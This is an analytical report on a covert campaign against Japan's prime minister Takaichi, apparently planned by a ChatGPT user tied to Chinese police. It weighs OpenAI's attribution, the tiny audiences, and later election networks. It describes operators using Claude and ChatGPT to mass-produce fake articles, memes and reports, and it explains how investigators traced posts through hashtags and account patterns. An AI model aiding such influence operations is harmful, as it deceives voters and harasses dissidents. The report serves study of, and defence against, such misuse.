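Anthropic found a similar pattern on a larger scale. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible response. The influence operations with the widest real audiences had access to state media, including radio and television. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic, for instance, had its material broadcast daily on an FM station.

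The operators who attacked Takaichi had no broadcaster and, as far as anyone knows, no account with a large following. Platforms had reportedly removed many of their accounts, and new ones start with no followers. More text would not have given them an audience. Asking Japanese influencers for support makes more sense, because they already had followers.

ChatGPT could have helped the operators more with their Japanese than with their planning. It might have suggested a more natural hashtag than "right-wing symbiont". It might also have helped them choose better targets or platforms, but a police unit with hundreds of staff can do its own planning. A refusal probably matters more to someone working alone, like the person in Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 fake headlines.

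## The posts that appeared, how they were traced and who saw them

OpenAI's investigators searched for the "right-wing symbiont" hashtag (右翼共生者) from the status report and found small numbers of posts on X, YouTube, the blogging service Blogspot, and Pixiv, a Japanese site where people share drawings. The earliest posts were from late October 2025.

### The posts by platform and date

| Platform | Date | What OpenAI found | Recorded audience |
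|---|---|---|---|
| Pixiv | 27 October | Five cartoons from one account, four of them labelled as AI-generated | At most 108 views for any meme on the site |
| YouTube | 27 October, 6 November, 18 November | Versions of one video of Takaichi, uploaded three times | At most four views each by 28 November |
| Blogspot | Account registered in October | Memes about a nationalist group and about American beef | No figures published |
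| X | November | The same memes with a revised hashtag, and English-language tweets about Taiwan | Typically no engagement |
| X | 19 November | Six tweets from an account that had attacked Chinese dissidents in January | Typically no engagement |

One of the Blogspot memes was a forgery. Its caption claimed that Takaichi had secretly met the representative of Issuikai, a Japanese nationalist group. Whoever made the meme had pasted her into an existing picture of the representative, Mitsuhiro Kimura. Many people called Takaichi far-right as a matter of opinion, but this meme presented fake evidence of a specific meeting.

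The same account posted a confusing meme about beef. In the title, it announced a "50% tariff shock" and complained that American beef had taken half of Japan's market, while in the caption it said Australia was seizing the opportunity. Australia would hardly benefit if the Americans had taken the market, and American tariffs apply to Japanese exports, not to the beef Japan buys. The title was also in Chinese and only the caption in Japanese, a bad mistake in a campaign that was supposed to sound like ordinary Japanese voters.

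The Pixiv account posted all its cartoons on 27 October. People use Pixiv mainly for illustrations and manga, so an unknown account posting cartoons about a politician had little chance of attracting attention.

On the same day, someone created a YouTube channel and uploaded a video of Takaichi with the English title "Right-wing Symbiotes". The video went up again on 6 November with the original hashtag and on 18 November with a new one, 右翼の共生者. The new hashtag adds の, a Japanese particle that joins nouns, a little like "of". Without it, the phrase is a string of characters that a Chinese reader would understand just as well. OpenAI considers the new version more idiomatic, so somebody had probably noticed that the first one sounded foreign.

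In November, accounts on X posted the old memes with the new hashtag and added criticism in English of Takaichi's 7 November remarks on Taiwan. A tweet of 19 November, which still used the original hashtag, called her "one of the most dangerous women in the world" and accused her of threatening to start a war with China. The October memes that OpenAI describes were about her supposed far-right connections and American tariffs, and no published example shows the operation calling her a warmonger before her remarks on Taiwan.

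The published examples cover only part of what the user reported. The status report covered five topics, but none of the examples concerns immigration, and only the tariff memes relate even loosely to the cost of living. Baker wrote in OpenAI's newsletter that the posts sought to inflame debates about immigration. OpenAI may have seen posts it has not published, or Baker may have been describing the plan rather than the posts.

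### From a phrase in a chat to posts online

OpenAI already had a user's description of the campaign when it went looking for the posts, whereas researchers who study covert campaigns usually start with suspicious posts and try to trace the people behind them.

The posts could be traced mainly because they used an odd hashtag, which made any post containing it plausibly part of the campaign. A search for Takaichi's name and "far right" would have returned a great many posts by real critics, and nobody could have told the fake ones from the rest.

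The investigators could then compare the posts with the rest of the status report. The user had listed far-right links and tariffs as topics, and the memes covered both. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because many people with no connection to Beijing were making similar criticisms. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Japan's Iron Lady*, written before Takaichi took office, called her "the face of a hard-right turn for Japanese politics". On 22 November, opposition activists in Okayama, in western Japan, accused her of neglecting living standards, following America and building up the military, according to a leaflet on the local Social Democratic Party's website. The combination of topics is stronger evidence than either alone, because few genuine critics would have attacked Takaichi over both Issuikai and beef, and fewer still would have used the same peculiar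 hashtag.

OpenAI also found that the accounts' creation dates clustered around late October, shortly before or around the time the user described the campaign as under way. But the dates would be weak evidence without the hashtag, because other people also had reasons to start posting about Takaichi and about tariffs that week. She had become prime minister on 21 October, and Donald Trump arrived in Tokyo on the 27th.

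Investigators used the YouTube channel to follow the campaign into November. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, the user mentioned only the original hashtag, so accounts that used only the revised one could have belonged to somebody else. The channel posted versions of the same video with both hashtags, so OpenAI concluded that the same operators had updated their hashtag. This seems right, at least for the channel. The other accounts that used the new hashtag also shared the old memes, and they went on to attack Takaichi over Taiwan.

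Finally, the activity of one X account connected the campaign with earlier attacks on Chinese dissidents. On 19 November the account posted five tweets with the original hashtag and a sixth in the same style without it. Its only previous activity was in January 2025, when it replied nine times to one tweet by Li Ying, a Chinese dissident better known as Teacher Li. Li had quoted a study by Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group. The replies insulted Li and the group and accused them of being foreign spies, and one included a cartoon that named the group's research director as a spy.

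The ChatGPT user had separately described operations against both Li and Safeguard Defenders. A single obscure account had therefore taken part in three campaigns that the user attributed to the "cyber special operations" teams. Real people also rarely spend five days abusing a dissident, post nothing for ten months and then post six tweets about a Japanese politician.

However, OpenAI's June 2026 publication described a group of ChatGPT users separate from the police, probably employees of a private Chinese technology company, who also asked for insults aimed at Li. An account that attacked both Li and Takaichi very likely belonged to someone working for Beijing's side, but the overlap does not show which organisation ran it. Such an account may also have changed owners, since accounts can be resold. According to DW's *Meta uncovers world's 'largest' spam campaign to boost China*, Meta believed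 that Spamouflage had largely bought its accounts.

### How strong the attribution is

OpenAI's account contains several separate claims about who did what, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

There is strong evidence that the posts belong to the campaign the user described. The user knew a hashtag that almost nobody had seen. A month after the YouTube channel appeared, none of its videos had more than four views, so an outsider was very unlikely to come across the hashtag there, let alone mistake it for a Chinese police slogan. The user had also asked for help with attacks on the same subjects in mid-October, before the first known posts appeared. The main weakness is that readers have to trust OpenAI's account of what the user wrote and when.

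The link between the posts and Spamouflage is weaker. OpenAI says only that the use of Blogspot and Pixiv "resembled" activity that Meta reported in 2023. Meta's *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (2023) names Blogspot among the more than 50 services that Spamouflage used, but it does not name Pixiv, although it mentions dozens of smaller platforms and forums. Blogspot is free and easy to use, so its appearance in both campaigns is very weak evidence that they are connected.

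There is better evidence connecting the user with Spamouflage. In one prompt, the user claimed that the teams had built a website with sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents, to put psychological pressure on them. The user called the site 精日展览馆, which OpenAI translates as "pro-Japan exhibition hall"; *jingri* is a contemptuous Chinese term for Chinese people who identify with Japan. The same words form the logo of revealscum.com, a site that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in May 2024. The logo was public, so the user could have seen it without being involved with the site. But together with the detailed reports on other operations, the match makes it fairly likely that the user worked with people who were also behind some of Spamouflage.

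That still does not make the anti-Takaichi posts part of Spamouflage, and it is unclear what would count as part of it. Meta's *Q2 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (2023) describes operators scattered across China who appeared to receive their internet access and content from a central source. The ChatGPT user described a team in one province and equivalent teams in others, which would fit this arrangement. If the teams share material, two accounts that post the same meme may belong to different teams, and researchers may be using one name for the work of many teams.

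OpenAI was stricter about this kind of evidence in June 2026, when it found an X account sharing images of the Philippine president that accounts from the "Nine—emdash Line" network had posted earlier. It called this overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection". By that standard, the shared memes alone would not prove that all the accounts attacking Takaichi belonged to one operation, though the rare hashtag is much stronger evidence that they did.

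OpenAI has published the least evidence for its most politically important claim, that the user was connected with Chinese law enforcement. It describes the user as "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement" but does not say how confident it is or how it knows. The company may have relied on account details that it does not want to reveal, because other operators would learn what to hide.

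Some of the user's subject matter supports the claim. The user described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. The user also said that plain-clothes officers had put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then circulated photographs of the posters as if they were genuine. A security official quoted by the user admitted that the operators had not carried through their attempt to use forged American court documents, but thought it showed potential. Someone preparing paperwork for the police would know such things, and a private internet troll probably would not.

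Meta's attribution of Spamouflage in 2023 makes OpenAI's claim more plausible, but the two are not fully independent. Ben Nimmo, now OpenAI's principal investigator, announced the earlier finding as Meta's global threat intelligence lead, DW reported. According to a speaker biography on the OpenAI forum, he had also been the first head of investigations at Graphika, a research company whose work on Spamouflage OpenAI cites. The two companies had different data, since Meta could examine accounts on its own platforms while OpenAI could read the user's prompts. But an investigator who has already traced one such network to the police may be quicker to attribute another to them.

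OpenAI explained more of its reasoning in June 2026. It said that some users' prompts contained terms typical of China's public security system, for instance in requests for risk assessments of protests, petitioning and traffic enforcement. But it concluded that it could not establish the users' precise affiliation. The Takaichi user probably worked for or with the police, but outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence for this is stronger than in the June case.

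### Other explanations

Coincidence is the easiest explanation to reject, because a Japanese critic could have invented the same hashtag but would have had no reason to write a meme's title in Chinese or attack Teacher Li. But the accusation of warmongering could have come from almost anyone who sympathised with Beijing. *Normalising disinformation*, published in ASPI's The Strategist, notes that China's embassy in Australia posted four videos criticising Japan and Takaichi on X on 19 November, the same day as the six tweets. On 24 November, an editorial in the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly accused her of gambling with Japan's fate by calling for war. By then, a patriotic volunteer could have picked up this line of attack from Chinese officials and state media without secret instructions.

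An outsider could also have seen the hashtag and reused it, but so few people saw the posts that this can't have happened often. The user might instead have found another team's posts and claimed credit for them. This is more plausible, since the user seems to have compiled information from several units. If so, OpenAI would still have found a Chinese operation, but the user's immediate colleagues would not have run it.

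The user may also have been a contractor. The private company in OpenAI's June publication probably worked for Chinese provincial governments, and its employees, like the Takaichi user, asked ChatGPT to polish work reports. "Associated with" is vague enough to cover someone at such a company. The stories about interrogations and plain-clothes officers suggest a police employee, although a contractor who wrote reports for a police client might also hear them. If a contractor ran the campaign, the police would probably still have been the customer, but it would be less clear who chose Takaichi as a target and who approved the methods.

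The possibility that an official exaggerated is harder to rule out. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reported that Chinese operators had used ChatGPT to write performance reviews of their propaganda for their bosses. Another Chinese operation had used it to produce marketing materials about its work. Superiors who read such documents may have no easy way to check foreign websites.

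OpenAI confirmed parts of the user's other stories, which suggests that the user did not simply invent them. For example, the user claimed that operators had created fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents before the dissidents could establish themselves there. OpenAI found five accounts that appeared to impersonate the dissident Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024. The story of the fake obituary for the activist Jie Lijian is weaker evidence of inside knowledge, because Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on the rumours of his death in October 2023 and the user could have read about them.

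The public evidence does not show how large the campaign against Takaichi was. OpenAI describes five cartoons, a video in three versions, a couple of other memes and perhaps a dozen tweets. One person could have produced all of this in a few days and then described it to a superior as a major operation. Hundreds of accounts could also have taken part, with the platforms removing most of them before OpenAI looked, but that possibility rests on the word of a user who had reason to exaggerate.

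A hoax seems very unlikely. A hoaxer would have had to pose as a Chinese official across many reports, set up accounts on at least four platforms and attack Teacher Li in January to prepare for a trick in October. They also could not have known that OpenAI would read the chats.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI has withheld the prompts, the full status report and most of what another researcher would need to repeat its search. The user mentioned a set of hashtags, but OpenAI has published only one and its later variant. It shows screenshots of some posts but does not say how many posts or accounts it found, and it gives no dates for the Blogspot memes. Meta released a downloadable list of Spamouflage accounts and websites in 2023, but OpenAI did not include a similar list for the Takaichi campaign.

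Anyone can still search for the two hashtags. OpenAI also links to the tweet by Teacher Li that received the nine hostile replies, so a researcher could look there for the replies and the account behind them, unless X has removed the account. Finding them would confirm that the account and its posts exist, but only OpenAI has the private chat needed to confirm that the user had named the hashtag.

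No outside researcher appears to have published independent evidence linking the posts to this user. Axios, CyberScoop and Lyngaas attribute the findings to OpenAI, and none describes finding the posts separately. Researchers have examined other suspicious accounts, including a separate network of at least 327 that BusinessWorld reported on, but that work does not test OpenAI's conclusions about this user.

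The lack of confirmation matters because OpenAI has an interest in the story. It presents its mission as building "democratic AI" and protecting it from authoritarian governments, and in this story its model refuses to help with a Chinese police operation. But OpenAI also published several details that make the story less flattering or less dramatic, including the request to polish the report and the tiny view counts. An independent group could settle much of the remaining doubt if OpenAI let it examine the prompts in confidence.

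X, Google and Pixiv could settle the remaining questions if they still have records of the accounts they removed, including when people created them, where they logged in from and how many others saw their posts. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't prove or disprove some of the user's claims without such evidence.

### How many people saw the posts

Hardly anyone saw the posts that OpenAI found. No version of the YouTube video had more than four views by 28 November, so the three together had at most 12. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, so the account with five cartoons had at most 540. These figures are probably higher than the number of Japanese voters who saw the posts, because some views may have come from the operators checking their work or from OpenAI's investigators.

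The tweets and Pixiv posts typically had no likes, shares or replies. Posts usually travel beyond an account's own followers through shares. Some people may have scrolled past the tweets without responding, but OpenAI has not published view counts for them, and a view may mean only that a page loaded.

These numbers are harder to interpret because other accounts had been removed. When a platform removes an account, its posts and their view counts normally disappear from public view. OpenAI could therefore measure only the posts that were still up in November, not those from the almost 200 accounts that the user reported losing.

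The surviving posts are unlikely to be a fair sample, because platforms tend to catch accounts that post heavily, copy one another or attract complaints. Accounts that few people see draw fewer complaints, so they have a better chance of staying online. A YouTube channel with four views per video may have survived because it had almost no audience, while busier accounts were already gone.

This bias probably affects the estimate of the campaign's size more than the estimate of its audience. If 200 accounts really existed, OpenAI saw only a small part of what they posted. But most of them had only a few days to find readers. Even if each had collected 500 views before its removal, the total would have been 100,000, fewer than the 150,000 views that a single tweet received in OpenAI's case on the Russian network Rybar.

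Because the investigators searched for particular hashtags, they would also have missed posts without them. Comments under other people's posts, for instance, often have no hashtag. The investigators found the sixth tweet of 19 November, which lacked the hashtag, only because the same account had used it in the other five. If a Japanese influencer did agree to help, the resulting posts might have reached far more people than the rest of the campaign, and nobody would have recognised them as part of it.

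The user's own tally of the unit's work on Western platforms is also modest, with less than 0.3% of at least 50,000 posts passing 300 shares or comments. The tally covers over 200 platforms and is not limited to posts about Takaichi, and OpenAI does not say what period it refers to. The user may have meant it as a boast, since 300 shares or comments would be a lot for most people. Some of the shares and comments could have come from the operation's own fake accounts, and posts below the threshold could still have had readers.

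A result this weak would not be new for a Chinese operation. Nimmo called Spamouflage "unsuccessful" too when Meta announced its takedown in 2023, according to DW.

OpenAI often rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. It did not rate the Takaichi campaign. In June 2026, OpenAI put a different Chinese operation in the lowest category because it had stayed on one platform and reached no wider audience. The posts against Takaichi appeared on at least four platforms, also with no sign of a wider audience, which would normally put them one step higher, in Category Two. More people have probably learned about the "right-wing symbiont" hashtag from news reports on OpenAI's findings than from the original posts.

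Low view counts are a weaker sign of failure for the operations against dissidents than for the campaign against Takaichi, which needed a large audience to turn Japanese voters against her. Nine abusive replies under one of Teacher Li's tweets can have their intended effect if Li reads them, even if nobody else does. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, become less active or given up entirely. OpenAI warns against taking these claims lightly, although Li's account was still active on 30 November.

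## Other networks that attacked Takaichi around the February 2026 election

In late February, within days of OpenAI's publication, two Japanese newspapers and an American research institute described other groups of covert accounts that had attacked Takaichi around the general election of 8 February. Most of these accounts were only weeks old, and none of the investigators connected them with the ChatGPT user.

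### The accounts and their messages

The business newspaper Nikkei found about 400 accounts on X. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Over 400 China-Linked Accounts Conducted Online Operations Criticizing Takaichi During Japan's Election*, which relies on a summary by the South Korean news agency Yonhap, the accounts spread hashtags such as "Takaichi Sanae, traitor to the people" once news of a snap election emerged in mid-January. They were most active around 19 January, when Takaichi announced that she would dissolve the lower house. At least 76% of the accounts were created in December or later, and X had restricted or frozen more than 40% by 4 February.

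Many of their posts tied Takaichi to the Unification Church, a religious movement from South Korea. The association could hurt her because Japanese voters have argued about the LDP's close ties with the church since Shinzo Abe's assassination exposed them in 2022. The assassin said his motive was his mother's large donations to the church.

The Yomiuri Shimbun reported on a much larger group of about 3,000 X accounts, examined by the social media analysis firm Japan Nexus Intelligence. The accounts were created between 19 and 24 January, just before the official campaign. About 1,000 posted attacks on Takaichi and the rest shared them. According to The Asia Business Daily's *3,000 Critical Accounts Active Ahead of Japan's General Election*, the accounts claimed in Japanese and English that she was buying votes from the Unification Church, had paved the way for a military build-up, and was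 making young people pay more for social security. Each account posted very little. An official at the firm thought the operators were trying to avoid X's spam controls, which can lock accounts that post a lot of similar material.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington, described 35 X accounts and nine channels on the blogging site Tumblr. Reuters reported that they accused Takaichi of corruption and portrayed her as a reckless, "cult-backed" leader who was taking Japan to war. They were a small part of a network of at least 327 accounts, according to Reuters, or more than 330, according to FDD's *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026). The largest cluster, with 151 accounts, was aimed at Americans and blamed Donald Trump for the fentanyl crisis. Others attacked Uyghur activists, accused the United States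 of rigging an election in Honduras, and promoted protests against Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines.

There is little information on how many people saw these networks' posts. Nikkei judged from the spread of the posts that their impact on the election was limited. The Asia Business Daily's article on the 3,000 accounts has no figures for views or shares. FDD found little engagement with most of the network it studied, but Reuters mentions a tweet about Takaichi and the cult that had more than 1,000 views and only two likes. That is a tiny audience for a national election, but about nine times the views of the most popular Pixiv meme from the October campaign.

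FDD attributes such numbers to other fake accounts, which reply to a post and repost it so that X's algorithm shows it to more people. Six accounts in the American cluster, each with fewer than ten followers, had received nearly 18,000 views this way by 12 February. Some of those views may have come from the network itself.

The operators probably used AI for some of their material. Nikkei mentions AI videos, and Japan Nexus Intelligence found images that appeared to be AI-generated. FDD's brief does not mention any AI material. The OECD's *AI-Driven Disinformation Campaign Targets Japanese Election* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, claims that the 400 accounts "directly led to harm" by manipulating public opinion. Nikkei's judgement that the impact was limited does not support this claim.

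### How strong the link to China is

FDD gives the most specific evidence of a Chinese link and concludes that the operation is "very likely" Chinese. X displays some information about where an account is based, which showed that several accounts in the network were in Hong Kong or had connected through the Chinese version of the Android app. The accounts also posted mostly during Chinese business hours, defended Beijing's treatment of the Uyghurs, and behaved like earlier Spamouflage accounts.

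Posting during Chinese business hours is good evidence of a link to China for accounts that posed as Americans, who would mostly have been asleep, but it is almost worthless for the accounts that attacked Takaichi, because Japan is only one hour ahead of China. FDD does not specify whether any of the accounts with a Chinese or Hong Kong location belonged to the Takaichi cluster. The case for linking that cluster to China therefore depends largely on its connection with the rest of the network, which Reuters describes as overlapping hashtags and other similarities in the messages.

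The best clues to the origin of the 3,000 accounts are in their language. The Japanese read like a translation, and some hashtags contained simplified Chinese characters. Japan and mainland China often simplified traditional characters differently, so a mainland form in a Japanese hashtag suggests that somebody typed it on a Chinese keyboard or copied it from a Chinese text. The accounts also used pictures from Chinese blogs and state media. None of this proves that the state was involved, since a private nationalist could make the same mistakes and copy the same pictures, but would be unlikely to set up 3,000 accounts in six days. Yomiuri wrote only of a "strong possibility" that the operation came from China.

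Osawa Jun of the Nakasone Peace Institute, a think tank in Tokyo, made a similar case in The Diplomat in August. IANS's *China expanding influence operations across Indo-Pacific* (2026) reports that Osawa described memes on X that called Takaichi a militarist and claimed Japan could not win a war over Taiwan. Osawa also found traces of simplified Chinese and images resembling those in Chinese government-affiliated media. The memes may well come from some of the same accounts, in which case Osawa's article is not independent confirmation.

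The evidence for Nikkei's 400 accounts is the hardest to assess. The Asia Business Daily reports that they were anonymous and posted the same content in coordination. That suggests an organised campaign, but a Japanese political group could also have run one. Nikkei must have had other reasons for calling the accounts Chinese, but the Asia Business Daily's summary does not include them.

Some of the investigators also benefit from finding Chinese operations. Japan Nexus Intelligence specialises in this sort of analysis and has worked with the Australian think tank ASPI on state-sponsored campaigns. Its study of the July 2025 upper house election counted about 9,400 accounts that behaved like bots, according to Asia News Network's *Certain claims spread rapidly on social media during Japan’s Upper House election*. FDD describes its mission as strengthening American security against the country's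 enemies, and its brief called for a permanent US government centre to counter foreign influence operations. Nikkei has less to gain, though it urged the Japanese government to act quickly.

These interests are a good reason to want lists of the accounts, so that others can check the findings, but they do not make the findings wrong. China's embassy in Washington called FDD's analysis "groundless". Google's threat intelligence team, which has its own data, told Reuters that Dragonbridge had become notably more assertive in the Asia-Pacific and had targeted Japan's political leadership. Reuters does not report that Google confirmed anything about the accounts FDD found.

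### Whether the October operators were involved

No published evidence shows that the people behind the October campaign ran any of these accounts. The campaigns share some features, but almost any two Chinese campaigns against Takaichi would.

| Found by | Size | Platforms | Active | Main attacks on Takaichi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A few memes, a video and some tweets; the user claimed to have lost almost 200 accounts | X, Pixiv, Blogspot, YouTube | From late October | Far-right links, US tariffs, later Taiwan |
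| Nikkei | About 400 accounts | X | From mid-January | Unification Church, calls to resign |
| Japan Nexus Intelligence | About 3,000 accounts | X | From 19 January | Unification Church, military build-up, social security |
| FDD | 44 accounts and channels | X, Tumblr | Around the February election | "Cult" backing, corruption, militarism |

The accusation of militarism is the clearest theme these networks share with the October operators, who took it up after Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan. But any pro-Beijing account could have copied it from Chinese officials. The Unification Church theme is slight evidence against a link, because the church was already an obvious weakness for the LDP in October, yet neither the user's plan nor the published posts mention it. The operators could have thought of it later, though.

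The ages of the accounts do not settle the question either. Almost all the accounts that Yomiuri and Nikkei described were too new to have taken part in October, but if platforms really removed almost 200 of the user's accounts within days, the operators would have needed new ones by January.

The wider network that FDD found also used Blogspot and YouTube, and an FDD researcher told Reuters that it was probably part of Spamouflage. The ChatGPT user also had possible links to Spamouflage, but that name may cover many separate teams. An account that took part in both campaigns, or an October meme that reappeared in January, would be better evidence that they were connected. Anyone who still has the election posts could search them for the two hashtags OpenAI published.

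It is also unclear how far the election networks overlapped. Some of Nikkei's accounts may be among the 3,000, since both groups were on X in January and wrote about the Unification Church, so adding the numbers could count some accounts twice.

The tariff theme in the user's plan had a precedent. Graphika's *Tariff Tirade* describes at least 1,070 X accounts that criticised American tariffs in April 2025, six months before the user approached ChatGPT. Most posed as Americans, with names such as BriannaShaw, and some gave locations like "CaliforniaCaliforniaCalifornia". They copied biographies and posts from real people, sometimes so carelessly that they answered a tweet about Bitcoin with a comment on drug manufacturing in China. Between 15 and 18 April, 96.7% of them used at least one of the same eight hashtags, and then they almost stopped.

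Some of these accounts posted about Japan under the hashtag #JapanSayNo, calling the country a "vassal state" of the United States and complaining about the American troops there. But they supported Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, and quoted his comments as an example of Japan standing up to Washington. The ChatGPT user planned to use the same anger over US tariffs against Ishiba's successor, Takaichi. In both cases the subject suited Beijing because it set Japan against its main ally.

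Graphika could not attribute the network to any known operation. It judged the operators "very likely" to be aligned with China's interests, which on its scale means a probability of 80% to 95%. Graphika, too, sells its analysis to companies and governments, but it published this scale and said that it could not name the operator.

### Open attacks and Japanese fakes

Meanwhile, Chinese officials and state media were attacking Takaichi openly, and they could reach an audience far more easily than covert networks could. ASPI's The Strategist argues that Beijing relied increasingly on these open channels in 2025, partly because researchers and platforms kept exposing its covert networks. References on X and in news coverage to China's war of resistance against Japan rose from around 16,800 in 2024 to about 780,100 between January and October 2025. Much of that rise must be due to the 80th anniversary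 of the war's end, but it still gave China's embassies and newspapers a ready-made story about Japanese militarism that they could apply to Takaichi as soon as she spoke about Taiwan.

China's UN ambassador called those remarks "a grave violation of international law" in his November letter and later wrote a second, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. Beijing also invoked the UN Charter's "enemy state clauses", which allowed the victors of the Second World War to act against their former enemies without the Security Council's approval.

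Sinopsis' *China's “Special Cognitive Warfare Operation” Against Japan and Its Trajectory* treats all this as a campaign that Beijing had prepared and was waiting to launch. It suggests that Takaichi's meetings with Xi Jinping and a Taiwanese representative at the end of October were among the triggers. The ChatGPT user made the request about two weeks before either meeting, so at least one person linked to the police was already working against her. That is consistent with advance preparation but does not show that China's leaders had a plan.

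Yomiuri and the Tokyo company Sakana AI tried to find when the campaign started, using about 400,000 posts critical of Japan, 320,000 from X and the rest from the Chinese platform Weibo. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Media*, such posts were few in the first three days after Takaichi's remarks of 7 November, rose briefly on the 10th, and surged on the 13th and 14th, when Beijing summoned Japan's ambassador. Yomiuri concluded that the Chinese government had probably spent six days deciding what to do and then started a large campaign.

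The timing alone is weak evidence, because the summons was news and many real people would have reacted to it. Sakana AI (2026) explains that its system, which combines three language models, generated many hypotheses from 1.1 million posts, and that Yomiuri then tested this one in interviews with officials and experts. The interviews matter because, with enough hypotheses, one is likely to fit the data by chance. Sakana AI also has a commercial interest here, because defence and intelligence is one of its two main lines of business.

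State media can also get their stories into ordinary Japanese news services without fake accounts. Lee's *PRC Cognitive Warfare Targets Japan's Security Normalization* describes Xinhua's coverage of a spring 2026 rally against missile deployments, which drew perhaps 20 to 30 people outside Japan's defence ministry. Within 24 hours, Xinhua published three articles about protests against Takaichi's defence plans. Its Japanese report on the rally appeared within an hour on the news pages of two large phone companies, Docomo and au. No major Japanese newspaper had covered the rally as a separate story. Xinhua's report was selective, but the rally was real and the source was named.

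Japanese people also produced plenty of misleading material about the election. AI-generated videos showed street interviews in which invented passers-by supported a candidate, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Political Videos Spread During Japanese Election* (2026). The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation* describes a fake video of two party leaders beside a communist-style logo, and a YouTube channel on which AI-generated grandmothers ranted about politics. The channel had nearly six million views, far more than any known post by the covert networks. Not everyone who shares such material means to deceive, as GMO Brand Security's *2026年2月衆議院選挙におけるSNS調査報告* (2026) notes.

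Takaichi's own side also faces an unresolved accusation. A man claims he was involved in making defamatory videos about her rivals in recent elections, and the weekly magazine Shukan Bunshun published a recording said to be of an online meeting between him and her secretary, Tsuyoshi Kinoshita. In a written statement to parliament in July 2026, Kinoshita denied creating, spreading or requesting any such videos, according to Jiji Press' *PM Takaichi’s Secretary Denies Creating Defamatory Videos* (2026). He acknowledged an online meeting with the man but said he could not confirm that it was the one in the recording. The opposition leader Junya Ogawa wants him to answer questions in parliament.

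### The landslide as a measure of the networks' effect

Takaichi won easily. Her party, the LDP, had held 198 seats and won 316 of the 465, according to *Japan’s Takaichi Landslide* (Pajon, 2026) and *Takaichi Romps to Victory in the Lower House* (RSIS, 2026). Bogusz puts the figure at 315. If the networks were meant to bring her down, they failed. But the result doesn't show how many votes they changed, because nobody knows how she would have done without them.

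Takaichi had several advantages unrelated to the networks. Her approval rating was above 70% when she called the election, young voters liked her, and two opposition parties had only just merged and had little time to introduce themselves to voters. Most lower house seats go to the candidate with the most votes in a single district, so a moderate lead in votes can become a huge lead in seats. If the networks had taken one vote in a hundred from her, she would still have won comfortably, and no one could detect the loss from the result.

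For the same reason, the landslide does not prove that the networks backfired. Pajon writes that Chinese pressure contributed to the LDP's victory, and Lee thinks Beijing's coercive diplomacy mostly increased support for Takaichi. Both refer to open pressure, such as threats and trade restrictions, which voters could see and resent. The main reports on the covert accounts appeared only after the vote.

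Some of the operators may not have cared much about the election result. Many of the posts were in English, an unlikely way to win over Japanese voters, and Yomiuri thought the 3,000 accounts were partly meant to damage Japan's reputation abroad. A later analysis by Yomiuri and Sakana AI also found an emphasis on English around the election, according to an AI-generated summary of Yahoo! News' *中国 2月の衆院選時も認知戦か* (2026).

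The size of the audience is a better guide to the networks' effect than the election result, and it suggests that the effect was small. Jiji Press' *LDP Fund Scandal, Centrist Party Security Policy Rapped on Social Media* (2026) reports that X users wrote about 5.27 million posts mentioning political parties in the first three days of the official campaign. If each of the 3,000 accounts had posted or shared ten messages in that time, their 30,000 messages would have made up less than 0.6% of the total. The networks also focused much of their effort on the Unification Church and militarism, whereas the October plan had included the cost of living. Jiji Press' *Tax, Inflation Most Common Topics in Social Media Posts* (2026) found that consumption tax and rising prices were the most common issues in posts before the campaign.

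These networks were also up against a politician who was very good at social media. Jiji Press' *LDP's Takaichi Overwhelming Rivals in Social Media Battle* (2026) counted 65 posts by Takaichi on X between 27 January and 5 February, averaging about 5,200 reposts each. That average is higher than the number of accounts attacking her in all the reported networks combined. Ishiba had averaged about 200 reposts in the previous year's upper house campaign. The enthusiasm was mostly for Takaichi personally, since her party's slogan appeared in only 90,000 posts, compared with 340,000 for Sanseito's.

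## How Japan, China, OpenAI and the platforms responded

Japanese voters voted on 8 February 2026 without knowing about the ChatGPT user. OpenAI published the case 17 days later, although its investigators had found the posts by the end of November.

### The timing of OpenAI's disclosure

The investigators' last dated checks of the operation were on 28, 29 and 30 November. OpenAI does not explain what it did about the case in the following 12 weeks.

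Part of the delay probably has a dull explanation. OpenAI collects its cases into periodic publications, and the Rybar case in the same one includes follower counts from 26 January. Takaichi had announced a week earlier that she would dissolve the lower house, so OpenAI was still working on the publication when the election was approaching. It could have released the Japanese case separately, though. (Some accounts give the wrong publication date. Jiji Press wrote that the findings came out on Thursday, 26 February, presumably because it was already Thursday in Japan.)

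OpenAI has not said whether it warned the Japanese government or the platforms before it published its account of the case. It had reason to stay on good terms with Tokyo. OpenAI's *AI in Japan* (2025), a policy blueprint for the country, came out in October, the same month ChatGPT refused to help with the plan.

There were good reasons to wait. In late November Japan had no general election scheduled and the posts had almost no audience, so publicity would have spread the smears much further than the operators had. During the election campaign, an American company's announcement that Chinese police had targeted the prime minister would probably have won her sympathy, and her opponents could have called that foreign interference too. A mistake about who was responsible would also have been hard to correct before the vote.

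But most of these objections apply only to a public announcement. OpenAI could have given X, Google and Pixiv the two hashtags in November at little risk, and the companies could have kept records of any accounts they removed. Researchers studying hostile accounts in January could have searched for the hashtags while the posts were still online. A private warning to the government would have been more awkward, because Takaichi led it and would have learned about a campaign against her that her rivals did not know about.

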